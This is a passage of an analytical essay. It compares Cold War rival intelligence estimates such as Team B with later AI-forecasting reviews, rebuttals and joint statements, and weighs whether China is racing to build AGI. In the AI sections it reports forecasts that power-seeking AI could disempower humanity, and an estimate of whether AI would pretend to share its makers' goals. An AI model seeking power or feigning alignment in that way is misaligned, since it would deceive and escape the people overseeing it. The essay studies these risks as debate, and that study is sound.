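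The committee also criticized the agencies for supervising the panel loosely and for discussing Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. It thought both sides focused so much on weapons that they neglected the rest of world politics.

Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent from an estimate and often did, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department.

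Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, saw nothing wrong with the panel's membership. He argued that if the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He also observed that Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability" within a year.

Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, objected that the committee had refused to decide whose estimate was correct. He thought nobody could judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate. That is a fair criticism of a report concerned only with procedure, though in 1978 nobody could yet know most of the answers.

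Pipes was still angry in 1986, when he complained that a retired CIA employee had drafted the Senate report and that an early version had accused the team of conspiring with the board. The committee removed the personal attacks after he, Graham and Nitze protested. He answered the charge that he had exceeded his mandate by saying that no official had ever limited it. He compared his study of past errors to the inquiry into the Challenger shuttle disaster, which looked beyond the faulty booster to the managers responsible. He argued that a team that left the CIA's methods alone would have had no effect after it disbanded.

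Pipes also wrote that nobody in all the newspaper coverage asked whether Team B was right. But much of his own evidence that it was right shows only that its ideas were influential. He cites studies by Carter's staff, a new nuclear strategy in 1980, and the many officials in Ronald Reagan's government who shared Team B's outlook.

### How Team B's claims turned out

Garthoff compared the claims with what the United States later learned. He was not neutral in this argument, since he was a former CIA analyst and had taken part in arms talks with Moscow, but much of his evidence consists of things that people could eventually count.

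| What Team B predicted or feared | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 |
| A mobile system for shooting down missiles | It never fielded one |
| A larger force of SS-16 mobile intercontinental missiles than the agencies expected | It deployed none |
| Conversion of SS-20 medium-range missiles into intercontinental ones | It converted none |
| A secret way of finding submarines without using sound | No such threat appeared |
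| Military growth free of any limit from the civilian economy | Spending grew by about 2% a year from 1976, and weapons purchases hardly grew at all |

American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing the system described in Team B's submarine claim, and Team B treated that lack of information as ominous.

Soviet leaders did not grow confident in the early 1980s, when Team B thought the danger might peak. In 1981 Soviet intelligence went on unprecedented alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies. Within ten years of Team B's report, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

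The agencies made some of the same mistakes as Team B. Until 1982 the CIA also thought that Soviet military spending was growing by 4–5% a year, and from 1974 to 1986 every annual estimate exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. But on the points that Garthoff checked, Team B always "corrected" the agencies towards greater danger. Lawrence Korb, a defence official under Reagan, concludes in the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* that Team B was right to call the official estimate flawed but wrong about the direction of the flaw.

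Good discussion did not guarantee a correct answer either. One of the panels that the Senate praised dealt with missile accuracy. At a joint meeting on 9 September, its spokesman, Roland Herbst, said his group believed that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the agencies thought, but admitted that it had no data on those in the two most important new missiles. The agencies raised their accuracy figures after successful Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978, but by the mid-1980s they had decided that the new figures were too high.

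### The missile threat of the 1990s

Congress revived the idea of a rival assessment twenty years later. In November 1995 US intelligence agencies estimated that, for at least 15 years, no country besides the established nuclear powers would develop or acquire a ballistic missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states. The estimate weakened the case for the national missile defence that many Republicans wanted, and in 1996 Congress ordered two reviews.

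Robert Gates, a former CIA director, chaired the first. Its members included Sidney Drell, a physicist experienced in arms control, and Jasper Welch, formerly of Team B. They examined the estimate itself and reported in December 1996 that they had found no political slant. They criticised the agencies for rushing the work, for sounding too certain and for leaving out Alaska and Hawaii. But they thought the technical case against an early threat was stronger than the agencies had made it.

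The second review, by a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, started afresh. Republican leaders in Congress recommended six of the members and Democrats recommended three. They included Paul Wolfowitz, another Team B veteran, but also Richard Garwin, a physicist who had criticised missile defence plans for decades. In July 1998 the commission concluded unanimously that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that Washington might have little or no warning.

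Six weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but American intelligence had not expected a third stage, and the commission seemed vindicated. Over the longer run, the 1995 estimate was more accurate. North Korea's larger rocket failed in 2006 and 2009, and by the end of 2010 no new country had tested an intercontinental missile. North Korea first tested one in July 2017, almost 19 years after the commission's report.

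It is still hard to call the commission wrong, because its five-year forecast counted from a decision that outsiders might not see. The forecast was far too early if North Korea decided in 1998, but about right if it decided in 2012. The commission assessed what these countries could do if they tried, while the agencies assessed what they would probably do. Korb treats the commission as a repeat of Team B, but its membership was broader. Agreement between Garwin and Wolfowitz carried more weight than agreement among Team B's members, although a balanced panel can still produce a forecast that nobody can score.

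### What the law requires

In 2004, after the intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Korb blamed decades of political second-guessing, which he thought had worn down analysts' resistance to pressure. Congress drew nearly the opposite lesson and required the agencies by law to challenge their own analysis.

Section 1017 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires the Director of National Intelligence to set up a process for alternative analysis, or "red-team analysis". The director must assign a specific person or office to ensure that the agencies carry it out "as appropriate". Another section requires regular reviews of finished reports to check, among other things, whether they distinguish evidence from assumptions and include alternative analysis where appropriate. A third provides an official who can hear analysts'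 complaints about bias or political pressure.

These provisions do not say which estimates need a second look, and they do not require outsiders. Team B had gone further in 1976, recommending that a new group of outside experts play the adversary, perhaps every second year, and report directly to the President, with no agency able to revise its work. In 1978 the Senate committee supported competing estimates on the condition that panels should not consist of people with the same preconceptions, but the law does not include that condition.

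### Capabilities and intentions

Forecasts of a country's future capabilities depend on its intentions, so rival teams making them cannot leave intentions out, despite the success of the two technical panels. In 1963 the agencies correctly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have over the next two years. For 1969 they expected 400 to 700, but the actual number was 858. The missiles for the near term were already under construction, while the later figure depended on how many Soviet leaders wanted. Most of Team B's mistakes in the table above were also about future weapons, and they followed from its view of Soviet aims.

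Pipes gave the related example of a man buying a knife, which means one thing if he is a chef and another if he leads a street gang. An analyst who claims to describe only the knife usually has some view of the man, and readers are better off if the analyst states it openly. It is more useful to distinguish what already exists, which a second team can count again, from anything that requires a guess about motives, including what weapons a country will have in the next decade.

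A guess about motives can still produce testable predictions. Team B predicted how many Backfire bombers the Soviet Union would have by a given date, and was wrong. Whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war is much harder to determine. Garthoff sees no evidence that they did, but concedes that nobody can fully settle the question even after the Soviet collapse. In a dispute over China's AI plans, claims about how many chips it has would likewise be easier to check than claims about its ambitions.

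### Does a one-sided team have its uses?

Moynihan and Wallop believed that Team B was useful because it was one-sided. Committees drift towards agreement, and determined critics will look for weaknesses that a balanced panel might politely overlook.

The CIA review of February 1977 upheld some of Team B's criticisms, though it described Team B's conclusions as "asserted, not documented". It accepted the charge of mirror-imaging and agreed that the agencies did too little analysis of Soviet thinking. Team B had also complained that the estimates compared American and Soviet strength without showing the reasoning. The review checked several recent estimates and found reasonable support for only about half of these comparisons. It rejected the suggestion that analysts had shaded their findings to suit government policy. The official responsible for the 1976 estimate thought some of the B Teams'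 views were extreme, but later gave the teams part of the credit for the closer attention that analysts paid to Soviet doctrine.

A hostile team can be good at finding faults in someone else's reasoning, but its own conclusion is much less useful, because anyone who knew the members could have predicted it. If Graham and Nitze had studied the secret files and decided that the agencies were exaggerating the threat, that would have been informative.

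Unlike a lawyer in court, Team B had no opponent arguing the opposite case and no judge to decide between them. The A Team did not argue the opposite case, since its members ranged from Air Force officers who shared Team B's fears to State Department analysts who did not. Nobody commissioned a third team to argue that the estimates were too alarming, although Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

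Whoever appoints a one-sided team also has to know which way the existing estimate is wrong. The advisory board was thinking of the underestimates of the 1960s and chose people who would push the figures up, at a time when the agencies had begun to exaggerate. Moynihan's example has the same flaw. He suggested that in 1962 the government might have appointed a Team B of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. But the agencies had cut most of that exaggeration from their figures in September 1961, and from 1963 they forecast far too few Soviet missiles. A team of doubters would probably have made those forecasts worse.

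## Have reviews and rebuttals of AI forecasts brought the two sides closer?

Reviews and rebuttals of AI forecasts have brought the two sides only slightly closer. They have shown quite precisely where people disagree, but they have seldom changed the estimates of the people criticised. The closest thing to a reconciliation was a joint statement by five prominent opponents in November 2025, and some of its shared predictions looked doubtful within a year.

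### The Carlsmith reviews

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve of them let Carlsmith publish their reviews, often with his replies. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). Seven were lower than Carlsmith's and five were higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, estimated 0.5%.

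Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, who estimated the same steps in 2023. The table shows their median answers beside the answers from Carlsmith and two of the individual reviewers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
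| People can build capable, planning AI systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but power-seeking ones | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
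| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their figures for those steps multiply to a 42% chance that people will have the means and motive to build such systems and will find safe ones much harder to make. Carlsmith's figures give 21%. But on the last three steps, the superforecasters' figures give 0.5% and Carlsmith's 25%. The two therefore disagreed mainly about whether people would notice dangerous systems and correct them in time, which their overall estimates of 1% and 5% do not show.

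Splitting the question into steps may also have distorted the answers. Soares and Kokotajlo warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people hesitate to go near 100% on any single step, so a long enough chain of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Kokotajlo's estimates for the six steps multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate, although the product of the step medians need not equal the overall median. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his steps came to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. Carlsmith agreed that the format might push estimates down.

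Some written exchanges cleared up confusions. Garfinkel and Carlsmith found they meant different things by "planning". For Garfinkel, a planner can reach better decisions by thinking for longer, like a chess player considering a move. Carlsmith only required that something like a simulation of the options help determine the choice. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith found that they both expected language models to keep improving as companies made them bigger, but disagreed about whether that would produce the dangerous kind of AI. Kokotajlo gave it about a 50% chance by 2030, and Carlsmith about 20%. Kokotajlo thought the difference hardly mattered for practical decisions, but Carlsmith thought it might.

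By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, which did not bring it closer to the typical reviewer's. After seeing the superforecasters' estimate of 1%, he moved only somewhat towards it. He said that their written arguments had not persuaded him much, that he was unsure how far to trust raw numbers on such distant questions, and that he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. All three reasons are reasonable, but the last would let an author discount almost any sceptical review before reading it.

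### A contest for critics

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that would change its mind. Entrants could address the probability of AGI by January 2043, or the probability that, if AGI were built by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. An anonymous panel of the foundation's staff would judge the essays. Two thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts involved.

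The foundation also published the judges' starting positions, a good practice found in adversarial collaboration. The judges' estimates ranged from 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from 5% to 50% for catastrophe.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest drew 135 entries. The six winners mostly argued that the danger was smaller or further off than the foundation believed. David Wheaton, for instance, estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default pretend to share its makers' goals. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be higher than they were, because people who expect to be either very rich or dead in 20 years have little reason to save and more reason to borrow.

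The foundation gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, which the foundation called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Together with the superforecasters' review, the prize brought the foundation's spending on criticism to $531,000.

A reader asked how much the contest had changed the foundation's views. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, replied that he would not interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the foundation had no single view and that a different panel might have picked different winners. His announcement gave no new range of estimates to compare with the old one. Another reader asked whether even one judge had changed a probability or found a new crux, but nobody answered in the discussion below the announcement.

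The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that nobody could tell which arguments the judges had found convincing and which merely well put, so most of the effort would be wasted. He had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay but had not thought of entering it. Another commenter, Daniel Eth, thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI, and Matthew Barnett pointed out that excited investors might pour money into AI and push interest rates down rather than up. These objections would have been useful to the judges, but the contest rewarded attacks on the foundation's position and had no stage for answering those attacks.

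### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two forecasts published in April 2025 soon came to represent opposite sides of the debate. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, described in detail how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades.

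The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written largely by Scott Alexander, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses on behalf of the AI 2027 team. The first is that important institutions adopt AI slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited hospital software for predicting sepsis, which missed two thirds of cases when doctors used it on real patients. Alexander replied that, by one study, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. He also argued that the AI 2027 scenario depended on adoption by AI companies, politicians and the armed forces rather than by hospitals.

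Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that AI must learn many real-world tasks through slow, risky practice, as self-driving cars did over two decades. Alexander answered that teenagers learn to drive in months. He concluded that the limit is how much a system learns from each example, and he saw no reason why that could not improve. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander observed that people had repeatedly mistaken the best forecasters of their day for the best possible.

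The other three claims he disputed were that people could control advanced AI without solving alignment, that "speculative" risks deserve less weight, and that it is too early to prepare for distant ones. He compared dismissing speculative risks to playing down Covid-19 in early 2020 because nobody had yet shown that it would spread worldwide. On distant risks, he pointed to problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, where people now wish earlier generations had acted sooner. Still, he called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", since both sides wanted transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

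In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the rebuttal "mostly talks past us". Alexander's main crux was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it because they believed that the main obstacles lay outside the technology, in laws, organisations and the need for real-world experience, and that a better design would not remove them. Their claim about forecasting elections concerned people with good polls and software, who would improve as their tools did, rather than a limit fixed by evolution.

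They declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past Alexander in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, where each side could ask basic questions in private before anyone published the result, and had held eight to ten of them in the previous year. Alexander had responded to a long essay carefully and politely, but they still could not work out where they agreed with him. Their experience supports what participants in adversarial collaborations said about published comments and replies.

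The AI 2027 team complained, with reason, that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to any probability of transformative AI by any date. They thought such forecasts were meaningful only within the other side's worldview, and expected 2027 to look much like 2025. Without a probability, nobody can calculate whether a given piece of evidence would bring the two sides closer.

### The workshop that could not find a disagreement

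In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. Larsen and Kapoor attended, as did Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist on neither team. They tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were "quite surprised when the effort failed", as they recalled in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

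*When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), explains why it is hard to find a test. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in important ways. Each group's assumptions allowed it to explain away unwelcome evidence.

In 2025, for example, AI models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Skeptics of rapid progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress could blame clumsy software and expect the problem to disappear once the software was fixed. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected rapid progress saw the start of an acceleration, while skeptics could say that these were the easy tasks and that progress would stop at the next hard one. In the terms of the 2023 risk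 project, such evidence has little "value of discrimination" because each side can explain either result.

The report still recommends collecting evidence, especially from inside AI companies. It suggests tracking how companies divide spending between staff and AI agents, what size of task they delegate, how long they use new models internally before release, and whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do. The last indicator comes closest to a crux, since one group expects such work to run out and the other does not.

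### What the five agreed on

Carlini brought Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them. The five rewrote it until all were satisfied and published it in November 2025. They listed 11 points of agreement and, for most of them, described what they still disagreed about.

They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, so that it does virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply.

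| Subject | What all five accepted | What still divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | AI could match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much a high score says about real work |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably | Whether such flaws will disappear within about ten years or take much longer |
| Strong AGI | It would not be a normal technology, and will probably not arrive before 2029 | The AI 2027 authors' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035; the other two did not expect it any time soon |
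| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people need other safeguards too | Whether those safeguards could hold AI far more capable than people |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation leads to an explosion in capabilities or runs into outside limits |

They also agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, that governments should hire people who understand the technology, and that nobody should give current AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

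The document is clearer than the earlier rebuttals, and Carlini, whose role resembled an arbiter's, probably deserves much of the credit. But he was looking for agreement, whereas an arbiter following Kahneman's protocol would have asked each side which result would count against its view. The five did not settle on measures that could distinguish their two futures, but they promised to keep working on them.

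Some of the shared predictions were also too loose to test, because people with almost any view could accept them. All five thought it "possible" that AI would master most benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none would be "that surprised" if it still failed to book flights in 2029. Their firmest prediction was that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The AI 2027 authors agreed with this "only barely".

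### One year later

Two results in late 2026 cast doubt on the prediction about science. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In early November an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

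A defender of the statement could argue that mathematics is not science because it needs no laboratory. This is partly persuasive, since Narayanan and Kapoor have always stressed fields in which knowledge comes from slow experiments, and a proof in quantum computing is little evidence of how fast AI could test a drug. A defender could also argue that the AI was not independent because people chose the problems and started the runs. That reading would make the prediction meaningless, since a human mathematician who solves a problem that a supervisor suggested has still discovered something. The five did not define "science" or "independently", so nobody can settle the question. But few people reading the statement in November 2025 would have expected results like these within a year.

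The joint statement's prediction about strong AGI has not failed, but some of the people who made it no longer seem to believe it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless AI companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Anyone near the top of that range must think strong AGI more likely than not before 2029, which contradicts the joint statement.

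They changed their minds because of an investigation rather than an argument. METR, the testing organisation behind the best crux of the 2023 project, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that from October 2025 Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests. METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

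Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be progressing roughly 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Lifland and his co-authors calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and called it "very unexpected". But if the true speed-up were 1.1, the same calculation would give only 1.08. METR said its 80% was a guess, and it removed from the public version the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change.

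The forecasts behind AI 2027 had also changed a good deal before this. When the scenario was published, the median dates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement, they had moved later, to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. Forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

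The five signed their statement when the AI 2027 team was unusually cautious. If Carlini had gathered them in April 2025 or November 2026, they might not have agreed about 2029.

On the same day as the November update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and restated their position. They call advanced AI transformative but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They do, however, give more attention to recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had said that the field was nowhere close to it and that they did not discuss it much. A year later, its prospects were among the first topics on which their new organisation planned to gather evidence.

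They could keep their main thesis because it had never depended on AI progressing slowly. In 2025 they had told readers not to count a disappointing new model in their favour or a new breakthrough against them. That position is consistent, and it means that most of what happened in 2026 doesn't count against their thesis. But they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. If METR's estimate is roughly right, it is early evidence that this is starting to happen, although a company whose human researchers work with fast AI assistants is still some way from one that doesn't need human researchers.

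### When opponents lean on the same assumption

When people who usually disagree make the same prediction, how much more we should trust it depends on whether they could have gone wrong for the same reason. Suppose two forecasters each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they will be right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. If both repeat the same newspaper, they will always agree but still be right only 80% of the time.

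The five had more in common than their reputations suggested. They had read the same benchmark results and seen the same models fail at the same simple chores. They also wrote that until strong AGI arrived, each time AI took over part of the research process, another part would hold things up, so research would speed up but not dramatically. If AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in October 2026, both sides had probably underestimated how much partial automation could do.

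The prediction about science may rest on a second assumption shared by both sides, that an AI would have to master ordinary errands before it could make discoveries. The statement seems to imply this by putting the prediction in the same item as the unreliable flight bookings. The proofs of 2026 suggest that the two abilities can develop separately. Since neither side doubted the assumption, neither would have challenged the other on it.

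The group did not include people who doubted such things. According to the statement, major AI companies were promising to automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Outsiders had good reason to distrust companies that were raising money on those promises, but a signatory who believed them would have objected to the sentence about 2029. Someone who expected AI progress to stall altogether might have objected to other sentences. Two famous opponents can seem to hold the most extreme views in a debate when others hold more extreme ones, and this could also happen in debates about China.

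All five wanted AI companies to tell the public much more about what their systems can do, and their agreement means more because they reached it from different premises. The AI 2027 authors feared a secret explosion in capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor argued that institutions cannot adapt to a technology they know little about. If either side is wrong about the future, the other's reason still holds. METR's investigation shows why they were right to ask, because the estimate that most changed the AI 2027 authors' forecasts came from inside one company, and the public cannot see part of the evidence for it.

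## Could these formats test whether China is racing to build AGI?

These formats could test part of the claim. Opponents could agree on ways to check whether the Chinese state is concentrating money, chips and researchers on AGI, because a large effort would leave evidence. The formats could not establish what Xi Jinping privately wants. The related claim that an American slowdown would give China the lead depends on several smaller questions, and forecasters could help with only some of them.

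### The case that China is racing

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, argues that AGI has gone from a distant hope to an explicit policy goal. It starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which made AI with "strong generalization capabilities" a research target. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a key lever in global technological competition. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 announced measures to pool computing power and look for new paths to AGI. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

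Jamestown also responds to the claim that Beijing only cares about using AI in factories and hospitals. It argues that wide use and advanced research support each other, since wide use brings in money and political legitimacy, while advanced research frees China from foreign technology. Officials who talk about factories may therefore want AGI as well.

The evidence about companies is more direct. Jamestown quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. In November 2026, jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with American ones on self-improving AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* also names the national government among those that share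 DeepSeek's goal of AGI.

Jamestown's argument about the national government relies heavily on interpretation. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, but says his speech presupposed the ambition to build it. It calls his 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement". It also concludes from an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, but the instruction it quotes concerns "general large models", a term that would fit a chatbot that writes both advertisements and computer code.

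### The case against

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue the opposite in their September 2025 essay for The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and see today's methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target and may not even consider it desirable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. When DeepSeek and Zhipu produced models that rivalled Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting the use of AI even harder, whereas a government racing to build AGI might have invested heavily in those labs.

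Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) agrees that Chinese companies are racing, but for efficiency, adoption and physical products. They train good models with fewer chips, give many of the models away so that developers around the world build on them, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) similarly says that Chinese officials care most about widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

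Much of this evidence fits either view. Brookings itself says that American chip controls and a shortage of money partly explain China's approach. A company that can't buy enough chips will work on efficiency whether or not it wants AGI, and efficient methods would also help it build AGI.

The Wire China essay is also more than a year old. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. According to jacquesthibs, one specialist called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet this authoritative, though others may read it as the journal's own opinion. The article suggests that some people near the top now take very powerful AI seriously. But a government that believes in such a danger might race to control it or slow down, so the article is weak evidence of which China will do.

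### One sentence in the Five-Year Plan

Both sides can find support in the plan that China published in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. In the translation Qian gives in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the plan encourages work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and tells the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many different tasks without matching a person at all of them.

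Someone who believes in the race could cite Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), which calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that the plan's next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models", so the term translated as AGI presumably means something else. A believer could also cite Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and notes military language about storming fortified positions. But his comment, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford, describes how central AI in general has become to Beijing's plans, and he does not argue there that China is racing to AGI.

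Someone who doubts that China is racing to build AGI can use the same collection. Johanna Costigan translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI" and notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, does not mention it. She infers that Beijing sees AGI as a worthwhile long-term line of research. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* said that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

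Qian's translation seems better, because Costigan's would make the plan list nearly the same thing twice. But if the plan treats AGI and general large models as different things, the industry ministry's 2025 instruction about general large models was probably not about AGI, which weakens part of Jamestown's case.

Even if everyone accepted Qian's translation, the dispute would continue. Qian accepts it and still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The sentence could have been written by a government that was racing or by one that wanted to keep its options open, so it should not change either side's view much. It would have been far more informative if it had included a date and a budget.

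Official silence about AGI is also weak evidence that China isn't racing to build it. Qian describes a state-backed lab in Shanghai whose system discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the company MiniMax, which said AI was writing 80% of its new code. American labs would call this a step towards recursive self-improvement. Neither Chinese organisation used the term, and Qian thinks they had no reason to, since automating research is useful whatever a lab believes about AGI.

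### A debate with one author

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an anonymous writer's debate between two invented characters. The Believer says China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and the Skeptic doubts it.

The Believer points out that in 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能. The Skeptic replies that a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the term as meaning AI that can do multiple tasks. The industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI", but the projects it described called for data centres with only 1,024 chips, and the same funding round also covered the metaverse.

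The Believer and the Skeptic then argue about DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The Believer takes this as serious recognition. The Skeptic answers that hardware companies such as Huawei had the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's next annual report was still about applications such as AI phones.

The Believer cites the 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, that the Bank of China had announced to support AI over five years. The Skeptic notes that this comes to $28 billion a year, which would also pay for robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. By comparison, Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year.

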